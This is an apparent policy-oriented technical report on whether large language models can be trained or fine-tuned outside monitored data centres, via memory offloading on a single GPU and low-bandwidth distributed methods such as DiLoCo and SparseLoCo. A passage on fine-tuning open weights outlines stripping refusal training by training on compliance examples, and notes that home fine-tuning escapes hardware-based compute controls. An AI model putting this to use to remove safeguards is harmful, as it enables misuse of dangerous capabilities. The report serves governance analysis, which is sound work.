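MegaTrain's full title, "Full Precision Training of 100B+ Parameter Large Language Models on a Single GPU", is accurate, but "training" here means running training steps on a model that already exists. The title does not mean that one GPU can now produce the kind of model that used to take a data centre.

The 120-billion-parameter model in the test was also an easier case than its size suggests. GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model, and according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them on each token. At six FLOP per active parameter, training it takes about 31 billion FLOP per token, compared with 84 billion for the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B, which uses all its weights. The test therefore required a lot of memory but fairly little computation for a model of that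 size. It also ran on an H200 server, not a home computer.

Yang and Wen fine-tuned a conventional 123-billion-parameter model, which uses every weight on every token, on an RTX 4090. So gaming cards can also fine-tune models of this size if the host machine has enough memory.

A GPU that sustains 250 TFLOPS would take four weeks to fine-tune a conventional 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3 70B, would require 9 × 10^24 FLOP and take about 1,140 years. Both would need around 1.2 TB of memory.

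### Fine-tuning open models

Pretraining on one machine does not threaten compute-based controls because it would take centuries. Fine-tuning is different because anyone who downloads a model's published weights benefits from all the compute used to train it. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/120,000 of 10^25 FLOP.

Hardware controls have almost nothing to detect when a model is trained on one machine. An RTX 5090 is rated at 575 watts, while the largest training runs draw more than 100 megawatts. The card's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, while the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 was 10^20.

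The MegaTrain paper gives some idea of how much a short job can change a model. Its mathematics fine-tuning more than doubled Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy. If a problem and its answer average 300 tokens, one pass through the roughly 276,500 training problems is about 83 million tokens, which the RTX 3090 could process in under three days.

The size of the gain is probably misleading, however. The dataset, MetaMathQA, consists largely of reworded problems from older collections, and Yuan and colleagues split it at random, so many test problems were likely variants of ones the model had trained on. They also counted only exact matches as correct, so part of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. The result shows that a few days of training on a gaming card can change a model's behaviour a lot on a narrow task, but it is weaker evidence that the model got better at mathematics.

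For governance, the more worrying use is removing safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons, by adjusting the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can adjust them again. An attacker could train the model on examples of compliance. This probably takes far less than a billion tokens, because the model already has the knowledge and only its refusals have to change. The offloading papers measured mathematics scores and training error, not refusals, so they are evidence that the attempt would be cheap, but not that it would work.

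Ordinary fine-tuning won't turn a weak model into a frontier one, and the companies that build frontier models now put a lot of compute into the later stages of training too. According to Lockwood's notes on MAI-Thinking-1, one reinforcement learning job (training by trial, error and reward) used 4,096 GPUs just to generate the model's attempts. The abilities of a model fine-tuned on one machine therefore depend mainly on the released model it started from.

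The strongest open models are also too large for one machine to fine-tune in full. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and said its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. At 12 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's training state would take about 34 TB, while a large server has 2 to 4 TB of host memory.

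LoRA uses less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. The frozen weights need no gradients or running averages, so they take 2 bytes per parameter or less. The open-source project KTransformers lists 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.3 TB of host memory for LoRA fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Three or four 24 GB gaming cards would provide enough GPU memory.

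Training with offloading on one machine is slow. At the 40 tokens per second reported in KTransformers' technical notes, a million tokens takes about seven hours and a billion takes nine and a half months. That is still fast enough for a small, targeted change to a model. The 40-token figure may also be out of date. According to the release notes for version 0.6.1, KTransformers is 6 to 12 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload and needs about half as much host memory as before. Kimi K3's weights would take up 5.6 TB at 2 bytes per parameter, so even LoRA would require an unusually large server or heavily compressed weights.

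Someone who wants to modify Kimi K3 can pay a service to fine-tune it. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* advertises fine-tuning priced by the token, with no hardware to buy or manage. Such a service has customer accounts and handles the training data, so it could check how customers use it and refuse some of them. Someone fine-tuning a smaller model at home faces no such check.

Renting GPUs also weakens the case that offloading has changed much. Before MegaTrain, people could already fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model by renting a dozen or more H100s for a few days. With offloading, they need one GPU and a lot of host memory. Luo and colleagues found H200s for rent at about $4 an hour in August 2026, so the four-week job on a 100-billion-parameter model would cost around $2,700. Offloading has made fine-tuning large models cheaper, and possible on a privately owned PC. A government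 could require rental companies to identify their customers and ask about large jobs, but the owner of a PC doesn't have to tell anyone about the job.

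## How can machines on slow links train one model together?

In Epoch AI's example, the 5,000 years it would take to train a 671-billion-parameter model over home broadband come almost entirely from synchronising the replicas at every step. At 32 bits per value, each machine has to send about 2.7 TB per step and receive as much again. The sum is:

total transfer time = synchronisations × 2 × parameters × bits per value ÷ link speed

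Low-communication training shrinks the parts of this formula that a developer can change. Replicas can synchronise less often, send fewer bits each time, and keep training while the data travels, so they spend less of the remaining transfer time idle. Another approach divides the model itself among the machines, so the links carry something other than gradients.

### Synchronising less often

The oldest remedy is to let each replica train alone for a number of steps and then average the results. Researchers call this local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm. Most earlier work synchronised at least every 20 steps, which is still too often for home connections. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, raised the interval to 500. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a round of training that goes like this:

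1. Every replica copies the shared weights θ and takes H ordinary training steps on its own portion of the data. These are the inner steps, and the inner optimizer is AdamW, a variant of Adam. Replica r ends up with the weights θᵣ.
2. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient.
3. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them into a single Δ.
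4. An outer optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights, and the next round starts from there.

The outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient. DiLoCo uses a rule called Nesterov momentum:

m ← β × m + Δ

θ ← θ − α × (Δ + β × m)

The number α sets the size of the update. The momentum m is a fading total of past pseudo-gradients, and β sets how quickly it fades. Changes that recur from round to round build up in m, while changes that reverse direction from one round to the next cancel out. If α is 1 and β is 0, the outer step just averages the replicas' weights, which is called federated averaging. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly on language models, so momentum is an important part of DiLoCo.

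Exchanging updates only once every H inner steps cuts traffic by a factor of H. With 500 inner steps between exchanges, transfers in the 5,000-year run would take about ten years, at 8 days per exchange.

A longer interval would cut traffic further, but it would also let the replicas drift further apart, which makes their average a worse model. In Douillard and colleagues' tests on a 150-million-parameter model, going from 50 inner steps to 1,000 did little harm. Larger models seem to tolerate long intervals less well. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and saw clear losses in quality at 500 steps. The large runs over the internet have used 100 inner steps or fewer.

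### Training while the data travels

DiLoCo sends less data in total, but it sends it all at once, and the GPUs do nothing while they wait. The fraction of time they spend working is:

H × time per step ÷ (H × time per step + transfer time)

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which three clusters train a 100-billion-parameter model over links of 1 gigabit per second. The example assumes a ring all-reduce, the usual way of averaging numbers held on many machines. Each cluster passes partial sums around a ring, then the finished averages, and so sends 2 × (C − 1) ÷ C times the size of the update, where C is the number of clusters. For three clusters and 32-bit values, that comes to 533 GB, which takes 1.18 hours to send. If the clusters train for 500 inner steps between exchanges and each step takes one second, training takes about 8 minutes per round, so the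 GPUs would work about a tenth of the time.

Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of the method, staggers synchronisation, as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes. The developer divides the weights into fragments, which take turns so that each synchronises once every H steps. With 24 fragments and H = 24, each replica sends one fragment at every step, so traffic is steady and its peak is much lower.

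The replicas also keep training while a fragment is being averaged, and apply the result a few steps later, when it arrives. By then it is slightly out of date, but this has little effect on quality when the delay is short. With two replicas and a long delay, the original version blended the arriving weights half and half with the local ones. With more replicas, Douillard, Rush and colleagues got better results by overwriting the local copy. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit compression reduces the load on the link about a hundredfold compared with standard training.

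DiLoCoX extends the overlap to a whole round, so the replicas send one round's pseudo-gradients while training the next and apply the average when that next round ends. In Qi and colleagues' test of a 107-billion-parameter model, the system processed 3,728 tokens per second with this overlap and 2,197 without it.

Overlapping hides the transfer only if the transfer takes less time than the inner steps, and this gets harder as models grow. The machines training the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 ran for about 38 minutes between synchronisations that took about 7 minutes. Epoch AI calculates that, on the same links, the two times would become equal for a model about 2.7 times as large. It assumes that a developer would train a larger model on a larger cluster, which would finish its inner steps sooner. Under its assumptions, doubling the model doubles the transfer time and shortens the computing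 time per round by almost 40 percent. If the computing time stayed the same, the model could be about five times as large.

### Sending fewer bits

The simplest form of compression is quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 sent its pseudo-gradients in 8 bits. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared several formats and found that 4 bits worked about as well as 16, but 2 bits seriously damaged the model. Quantisation alone therefore cuts the data sent by a factor of about eight compared with 32-bit values.

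To save more, a replica can leave most of the values out. Top-k selection sends only the k largest entries of the pseudo-gradient and treats the others as zero. On its own this loses a lot of information, since a weight that needs a small change in every round would never get it. Error feedback fixes that by having each replica keep a record, e, of what it has not yet sent:

e ← β × e + Δ

sent ← the largest entries of e, quantised

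e ← e − sent

Suppose a weight needs a change of 0.1 in every round and only entries above 0.35 are large enough to be sent. With β = 0.95, the record for that weight grows from 0.1 to 0.195, then 0.285, then 0.371. The replica sends it in the fourth round, so the accumulated change arrives late and slightly reduced, at 0.371 instead of 0.4.

SparseLoCo combines these techniques with DiLoCo's inner steps. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found that simply adding top-k selection to DiLoCo gave poor results, with or without error feedback. They then dropped the outer momentum and kept only the error record. Both are fading totals of past pseudo-gradients, so they suspected that the error record could replace the momentum.

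They tested this by giving each replica its own momentum in place of the shared one, and then by deleting the largest entries of that momentum after each round, as error feedback does. Neither change noticeably affected the model's final error, but removing momentum altogether clearly increased it. In their tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, SparseLoCo outperformed DiLoCo while sending far less data.

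SparseLoCo also works with 2-bit values, which performed badly for Douillard, Rush and colleagues. Error feedback is probably the main reason, because whatever the rounding loses in one round goes back into the record. The quantiser probably helps too. It sorts the selected values into four bins, and the replica sends a small lookup table with the average of each bin, so the receiver can turn the 2-bit codes back into approximate values.

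### Deriving the 4,400-fold reduction

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each peer ran at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. SparseLoCo splits every weight matrix into 64 × 64 blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest values from each block.

The receiver needs to know where each value belongs. There are 4,096 possible positions in a block and 2^12 = 4,096, so a position takes 12 bits. The value itself takes 2 bits, for a total of 14. The compression ratio is:

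(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Most of the data the replicas send specifies the positions of values. In theory, a more efficient code could reduce each position to about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that the encoding took too long. The compression ratio also depends on the baseline, and would be 73 against 16-bit pseudo-gradients.

Covenant-72B used 30 inner steps per round, so it reduced communication by a factor of about 4,400 (30 × 146) compared with 32-bit synchronisation at every step. The table applies this reduction to the 671-billion-parameter example. It uses unrounded figures, which give 5,300 years for standard training instead of Epoch AI's rounded 5,000, and assumes uploads and downloads happen one after the other.

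| Method | Time per synchronisation | Synchronisations | Total transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 32-bit | 8.3 days | 235,000 | 5,300 years |
| 30 inner steps | 8.3 days | 7,800 | 180 years |
| 146-fold compression | 82 minutes | 235,000 | 36 years |
| Both | 82 minutes | 7,800 | 1.2 years |
| Both, 20 peers, each downloading every other peer's update at 60 megabits per second | 13.6 hours | 7,800 | 12 years |
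| The same, downloading at 500 megabits per second | 2.2 hours | 7,800 | 2 years |

### Downloads that grow with the number of peers

The last two rows of the table are needed because the 4,400-fold figure assumes that a replica downloads no more than it uploads. This is roughly true of a ring all-reduce, where the machines add up the numbers along the way, so the result stays the same size however many take part. Top-k selection breaks this assumption because each peer picks different positions. In Covenant-72B, each peer uploaded its update once to online storage, then downloaded the updates of all the other peers that counted in that round. Each peer's downloads therefore grow with every peer that joins, while its uploads stay the same.

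Thirty-seven of these compressed updates take up as much space as one complete average in 8-bit format. With more peers than that, it would use less bandwidth to have a central server add up the updates and send out the result.

Covenant-72B's reported speed is also hard to reconcile with its stated link limits. Lidin and colleagues assumed links of at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, and they report an average of 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of training, so that the GPUs worked 94.5 percent of the time. One compressed update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes more than two minutes, and downloading 19 such updates at 500 takes about ten. If the GPUs had waited for all these transfers, they would have worked only about 62 percent of the time, so either much of the transfer overlapped with training or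 the links were faster than the stated limits.

The 4,400-fold figure also excludes memory requirements and any extra training needed to make up for quality lost to infrequent synchronisation. Every peer holds a complete replica, and at 12 bytes per parameter a 671-billion-parameter model needs about 8 TB for its training state.

### Learners that don't wait for each other

All the methods described so far synchronise the replicas on a common schedule, so one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes the schedule. It divides the chips into independent groups called learners, each with its own replica. A central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary CPUs, keeps the official copy of the weights.

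The learners train continuously and report to the synchroniser the number of steps taken and tokens processed. When a fragment's turn comes, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. It collects the fragment from those learners, averages the changes, applies the outer optimizer and sends out the new version. A learner that misses the deadline is left out of that average and picks up the current weights when it can.

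In most of Douillard, Rush and colleagues' experiments, the quorum was a single learner. To avoid ignoring learners that are only slightly late, the synchroniser adds a grace window. It calculates how much time is left before the learners are due to receive the new fragment, and waits for part of that time so that more of them can report.

Because learners work at different speeds, the synchroniser gives each one a weight in the average:

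weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Among learners with the same batch size, the weight is proportional to the number of tokens processed. A learner that has lost half its chips processes half as many tokens per step and gets only a quarter of the normal weight, because its changes come from smaller batches and are noisier.

Different learners change the model in almost unrelated directions, so a plain average of their changes shrinks as the number of learners grows. To correct for this, Douillard, Rush and colleagues average the lengths and directions of the changes separately for most of the model. This made little difference with eight learners but helped a lot with sixteen.

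Researchers tested Decoupled DiLoCo by simulating hardware failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster that size has a failure about every 26 seconds. Standard training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure and expand again later did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners. The actual training runs used only thousands of chips, and the models had up to 9 billion parameters.

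Decoupled DiLoCo can also mix chip types. In one experiment, four learners ran on one generation of Google's TPU chips and four on another. The slowest learner was 18 percent behind the fastest before the researchers added random delays. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. With a quorum of one, the chips were never idle, but the synchroniser usually merged only one learner's work and the model got worse. Adding the grace window restored the model's quality while keeping all the chips busy.

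Google built this for its own data centres, where failures and leftover older chips are expensive problems. The same properties would suit anyone with mixed hardware in several places, although the tests did not involve consumer internet connections.

### Averaging with one or two peers

Decoupled DiLoCo still needs someone to run the synchroniser, but gossip methods don't, because each replica averages its weights with just a few others and information spreads through the network over several rounds. If replicas pair up at random, each round of averaging roughly halves the expected squared disagreement between them.

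*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) combines gossip with DiLoCo's inner and outer steps. In its method, GASLoC, each replica exchanges weights with one or two random peers after its inner steps. If every replica is connected to every other, GASLoC is the same as DiLoCo. Each replica's traffic depends on how many partners it has in a round, so it stays constant as the network grows. That would solve the download problem, but the replicas exchange full copies of the weights, and the paper doesn't test gossip combined with SparseLoCo's compression.

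GASLoC also lets replicas take different numbers of inner steps, chosen so that everyone finishes a round at about the same time:

transfer time + inner steps × time per step = the same for every replica

In a simulation with eight replicas, seven had links of 1 gigabit per second and one had a link a tenth as fast. The slow replica took 15 inner steps while the others took 30, so the others didn't have to wait for it. With two partners per round, the slow replica had time for only one step. GASLoC reached a given error sooner than DiLoCo, which had to wait for the slow link every time. The largest model in these experiments had 551 million parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method works for large models.

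Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at the startup Pluralis Research split the averaging into two parts. The first averages all the replicas' weights from the end of the previous round, and runs in the background while the replicas take their inner steps. Each replica meanwhile continues from its own version of those weights, so it starts slightly off the common average but never from outdated weights. The second part, which is optional, makes each replica stop and average its latest changes with a random partner.

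In a simulation with eight replicas of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 100 inner steps and links of 200 megabits per second, DiLoCo's GPUs work 53 percent of the time. With only the background averaging, they work 100 percent of the time, but the model is slightly worse. Training on a trillion tokens would take about 16 weeks instead of 29. At 100 megabits per second, the background transfer no longer fits into 100 inner steps, and the GPUs work 56 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for DiLoCo. Gossip is also less affected by dropped connections, because a failed exchange between two replicas only makes the averaging a little less thorough, whereas a ring all-reduce has to start again.

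### Splitting the model across machines

All of these methods give every participant a full replica of the model, which rules out most home computers if the model is large. The alternative is pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds a few consecutive layers. A machine receives activations from the one before it, runs its own layers and passes the result on. In the backward pass, gradients the same size as the activations travel the other way.

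This traffic depends on the number of tokens and the model's width, d, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers. Epoch AI credits *SWARM parallelism*, a 2023 paper by Ryabinin and colleagues, with the square-cube law, the argument that makes this approach attractive. The number of weights in a layer is proportional to d², so doubling the width doubles the traffic per token but quadruples the arithmetic per token in each layer. A machine therefore spends a smaller share of its time on communication as the model gets wider. The name comes from a batch of d tokens, for which traffic grows with d² and arithmetic with d³.

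Training this way is still slow over a home connection. Covenant-72B has a width of 8,192, so at 16 bits per number, a machine in the middle of the chain has to upload about 16 KB of activations and 16 KB of gradients for each token. An upload speed of 60 megabits per second limits it to about 230 tokens per second.

An RTX 5090, the gaming card that sustained 238 TFLOPS in the Puro-2B training run, can hold the training state of about two of these layers. It could process about 22,000 tokens per second through them, but the link would limit it to about 1 percent of that rate.

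Pluralis Research found a way to close most of this gap by restricting the activations that pass between machines to far fewer dimensions, which makes them up to 100 times smaller. The RTX 5090 in this example would need about that much reduction. The company has trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way, one of them on volunteers' machines.

The square-cube law assumes that a machine holds the same number of layers as the model gets wider, but a card with fixed memory can't. It holds a fixed number of weights, so its arithmetic per token stays the same while the traffic per token goes up. Memory offloading would help, because a PC with 256 GB of host memory has room for the training state of about 23 of Covenant-72B's layers. If the RTX 5090 could still sustain 238 TFLOPS while streaming them, it would need only about 1,900 tokens per second to stay busy, and about eightfold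 compression would be enough. The chain would also shrink from 40 machines to four, although each token would have to wait for much more computation at each machine.

A chain also breaks when one machine leaves. SWARM routes work around machines that fail or fall behind, which requires spare machines that hold the same layers.

DiLoCoX sends only pseudo-gradients over slow links, never activations. Each cluster holds a complete replica of the model and splits it into pipeline stages among its own GPUs, which have fast connections, so no single GPU has to hold the whole model. After the inner steps, each GPU averages the pseudo-gradient for its part of the model with the GPUs that hold the same part in other clusters.

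Qi and colleagues compressed the data with 4-bit quantisation and a low-rank approximation, which replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. They avoided top-k selection because it doesn't work with a ring all-reduce. For the 107-billion-parameter model, the low-rank step halves the data, and going from 16 bits to 4 cuts it by another factor of four. With 125 inner steps, the total reduction is 1,000-fold.

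DiLoCoX's advertised speedup of 357 times is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline is standard training over a link of 1 gigabit per second, which nobody would attempt in practice. That baseline processed 10.4 tokens per second, compared with 3,728 for DiLoCoX. DiLoCoX's rate works out at about 15 TFLOPS for each of the 160 Nvidia A800 GPUs, while MegaTrain got eight times as much from a single A100, even though it streamed every layer from host memory. Qi and colleagues also emulated the slow link in software and trained for only 4,000 steps, so the experiment shows that the design runs at this scale but not that it can finish training a good model.

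### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Slow connections matter much less in reinforcement learning because most of the work is generating traces, the model's attempts at problems. Machines can do that without communicating with each other.

A machine that generates traces needs only the weights, at 2 bytes per parameter or less, and not the gradients or optimizer state. It sends back text, and a 60-megabit link can upload a 10,000-token trace, about 40 KB, in a few milliseconds. Receiving the new version of the model after each update takes much longer. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that is 64 GB, or almost two and a half hours at 60 megabits per second.

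In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines don't wait for that transfer. They keep generating traces with the version they have while the new weights arrive in the background. According to Epoch AI, that version is often two to five updates behind the latest one. A slightly old model still produces useful traces, because a trace's score depends on whether its answer is right, and the model that learns from it doesn't have to be exactly the one that wrote it. The training machines have to do some extra arithmetic, running each trace through the current weights before they can compute gradients.

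Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run used this method to train a 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 machines on the internet contributing traces. In this kind of training, the model usually makes a group of attempts at the same problem and learns from how each one scored relative to the others, so it learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. INTELLECT-2 discarded the traces from those attempts and generated more, which shifted more of the work to the machines producing traces. Those machines ended up using four times as much computing power as the ones doing the training.

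Those training machines still have to exchange gradients, so they need fast links or one of the methods above. But they can be a small share of the machines, and the rest can be almost any GPU with enough memory to run the model. Pretraining can't be split this way, because every machine has to compute gradients that update the weights.

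## What has been trained over slow links, and how good are the models?

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026, appears to be the largest published model pretrained over the internet. Its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The table compares it with the other main runs and tests. The compute figures come from the six-FLOP rule, except the one for Pluralis-8B, which its developers measured.

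| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, FLOP | Hardware | Links | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | Internet | Up to 14 approved groups of eight GPUs |
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | Internet | Approved groups only |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 (reinforcement learning) | 32 billion | – | – | – | Internet | More than 800 machines writing traces |
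| DiLoCoX, 2025 (test) | 107 billion | Not stated | – | 160 A800s | 1 gigabit per second, emulated | One research team |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Eight or more B200s per peer | Internet | Open to all, up to 20 peers per round |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 (largest model in the paper) | 9 billion | 141 billion | 8 × 10^21 | Google TPUs | Data-centre network | Google |
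| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Mostly gaming and workstation cards | Internet, 200 megabits per second or more | About 60 contributors at a time, plus the company |

INTELLECT-2 has no compute figure because the six-FLOP rule describes pretraining, and reinforcement learning starts from a model that someone has already pretrained.

Most of these runs used top data-centre GPUs. The servers were connected over the internet, but the GPUs inside each server still communicated over fast links. Each Covenant-72B peer, for example, split its copy of the model among its own GPUs.

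### Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues trained the model almost entirely on web text. Anyone with eight B200s, which are GPUs of the generation before Rubin, could join without permission. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards its members for contributing computing power. In each round, a validator program tested how much the participants' updates reduced the model's error on samples of text, and chose at most 20 updates to average. It chose 16.9 per round on average, which represented the work of about 135 GPUs. At least 70 different participants contributed over the run.

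Covenant-72B's GPUs spent 94.5 percent of each 21-minute round training, while INTELLECT-1's spent about 82 percent of their time training, though that model was a seventh of the size. Covenant-72B's 6,190 rounds would take 91 days at its pace. Each peer processed about 9,800 tokens per second, which works out to roughly 540 TFLOPS per GPU, a little over twice the speed of the RTX 5090s that trained Puro-2B.

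The 94.5 percent excludes work that never reached the model. An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, so about 30 percent of the updates went unused. Lidin and colleagues wanted some spare peers to immediately replace any contributor that dropped out. The validator also had to reject updates that looked copied or faulty, a problem that a company training on its own machines doesn't have.

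### How good Covenant-72B is

Lidin and colleagues tested the pretrained model on seven multiple-choice benchmarks without giving it worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of them. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. In HellaSwag the model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, and in WinoGrande it picks which of two things a sentence refers to. K2 Diamond and LLaMA-2-70B were trained conventionally in data centres.

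| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 Diamond, 65B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven benchmarks, MMLU and an easier version of ARC, and beat K2 Diamond on three. It used less training compute than either model, and LLaMA-2-70B used about 1.75 times as much as Covenant-72B.

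Covenant-72B took the lead on MMLU only at the end of training, though. Just before then it scored 62.5, three points behind LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues then trained it on 14.2 billion tokens of better material, including instructions, synthetic web text, code and mathematics. These were about 1.3 percent of all the tokens, and the score rose to 67.1. A good part of the result therefore depends on the choice of data, which has nothing to do with slow links.

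The baselines are also old. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and K2 Diamond dates from 2024. The comparison omits Llama 3 70B, which is about the same size as Covenant-72B and was trained on about 14 times as many tokens. The benchmarks show that scattered servers can produce a model about as good as a large open model from 2023. They can't show how much the slow links reduced quality, because that would require comparison with a second 72-billion-parameter model trained on the same data in one cluster. Lidin and colleagues did not train one, and they say the comparisons are not fully controlled.

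After pretraining, they fine-tuned a chat version on another 14.8 billion tokens, without using the network of peers. The chat version scored 63.9 percent on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics word problems, compared with 79.0 for K2's chat model and 52.2 for LLaMA-2-70B's. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it beat all three baselines with 26.3 percent. These scores depend heavily on the fine-tuning data, so they are even weaker evidence about internet training.

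The earlier internet runs produced much weaker models. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, well below the 41.7 percent of the smaller LLaMA-2-7B. Consilience 40B used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven benchmarks. It scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what random guessing gives on four-option questions. The reason isn't clear. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from its first run while the project was still under way, and part of its training data was code and text in other languages, which these English tests don't cover. Consilience also used a different optimizer, DeMo, which synchronises at every step.

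### The unexplained 70 seconds

Lidin and colleagues give link speeds of 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. At those speeds, a peer would need 145 seconds to upload its update, about twice the 70 seconds they report for the whole communication phase, including downloads.

Lidin and colleagues offer no explanation. Overlapping the transfers with training would account for it, but they describe peers training, then communicating, then training again. The only work they overlap with the transfer is moving the optimizer state back onto the GPU. Faster links are therefore the likelier explanation.

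The limits may have been in megabytes per second rather than megabits. The upload would then take 18 seconds, and downloading 16 to 19 updates from other peers would take 64 to 76 seconds, which is close to the reported figure. This explanation also roughly fits a smaller run cited in the paper, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 peers. The reported transfer time for that run is 12 seconds, compared with an estimate of about a minute at the stated speeds and about 8 seconds if the speeds were in megabytes.

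If that is right, the peers had connections of about 4 gigabits per second down and 0.9 up, which are common for data-centre servers but rare in homes. Covenant-72B would then be good evidence that servers in different data centres can train a 72-billion-parameter model together over the public internet, but weak evidence that household broadband would be fast enough.

### The 107-billion-parameter test

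DiLoCoX trained the largest model in the table, but for 4,000 steps, less than 2 percent of a full training run the size of DeepSeek's. Qi and colleagues, who work at a China Mobile subsidiary and Zero Gravity Labs, used 20 servers with eight A800s each, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market.

The paper doesn't state how many tokens the model saw, or the batch size needed to calculate it. The dataset was WikiText-103, which contains only about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Matching Covenant-72B's token count would have taken thousands of passes through the dataset, so the model almost certainly saw far fewer tokens.

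The model ended with a loss of 4.20, against 3.90 for standard training with the same number of steps. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. These losses correspond to perplexities of 67 and 49, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, which understates it. Most of the gap seems to come from compression, since the loss was 4.02 without their adaptive compression and 4.15 without overlapping the transfers. Both models were still poor at that point, and the gap might have narrowed or widened over a full run.

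### Training on consumer cards

Pluralis-8B is the only pretraining run in the table known to have relied mainly on GPUs that weren't data-centre models. Pluralis Research trained it between 14 May and 23 June 2026 (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). The company split the model into seven pipeline stages, so a contributor could join with a single GPU. The GPU needed at least 24 GB of memory, and its host machine needed 80 GB of memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second.

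Over the 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part. Of these, 55 percent had RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards, 23 percent had professional workstation cards, and 22 percent had the L40S, a modest data-centre GPU. Machines with gaming cards fell from about half of those online in late May to about 40 percent a month later, and the L40S became the most common model.

Half of the machines had 504 GB of host memory or more, and the median download speed was 703 megabits per second. Many were probably servers, perhaps rented by the contributors, rather than typical gaming PCs. The run is solid evidence that cards with 24 to 96 GB of memory can pretrain a model together over the internet, but weaker evidence of what people could do with the computers they have at home.

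Pluralis also ran 44 machines of its own alongside about 60 from contributors. Its machines handled all of the first and last stages, which had 30 percent of the pooled computing power, and part of every stage in between. They also averaged all the weights, and a Pluralis server controlled who could join and assigned them to stages.

The company received 3.3 million requests to join the run from 612 internet addresses, most of them sent by software that kept retrying. It admitted 208 of those addresses at least once and turned most requests away because the run was full. Adding machines doesn't always help, since more copies of a stage drift further apart between averaging steps. Avraham and colleagues therefore added no machines to their slowest stage, expecting slower learning to outweigh the extra speed.

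The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of rated computing power, that is 63 percent of what a cluster of H100s achieves with Llama 3.1 8B. A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, and the GPUs in the middle stages were busy only 42 to 50 percent of the time. Pluralis had put more machines there than the pipeline needed so that it wouldn't slow down when contributors left, which happened 607 times. A mass departure about two-thirds of the way through made the loss jump, but it recovered within a few thousand steps.

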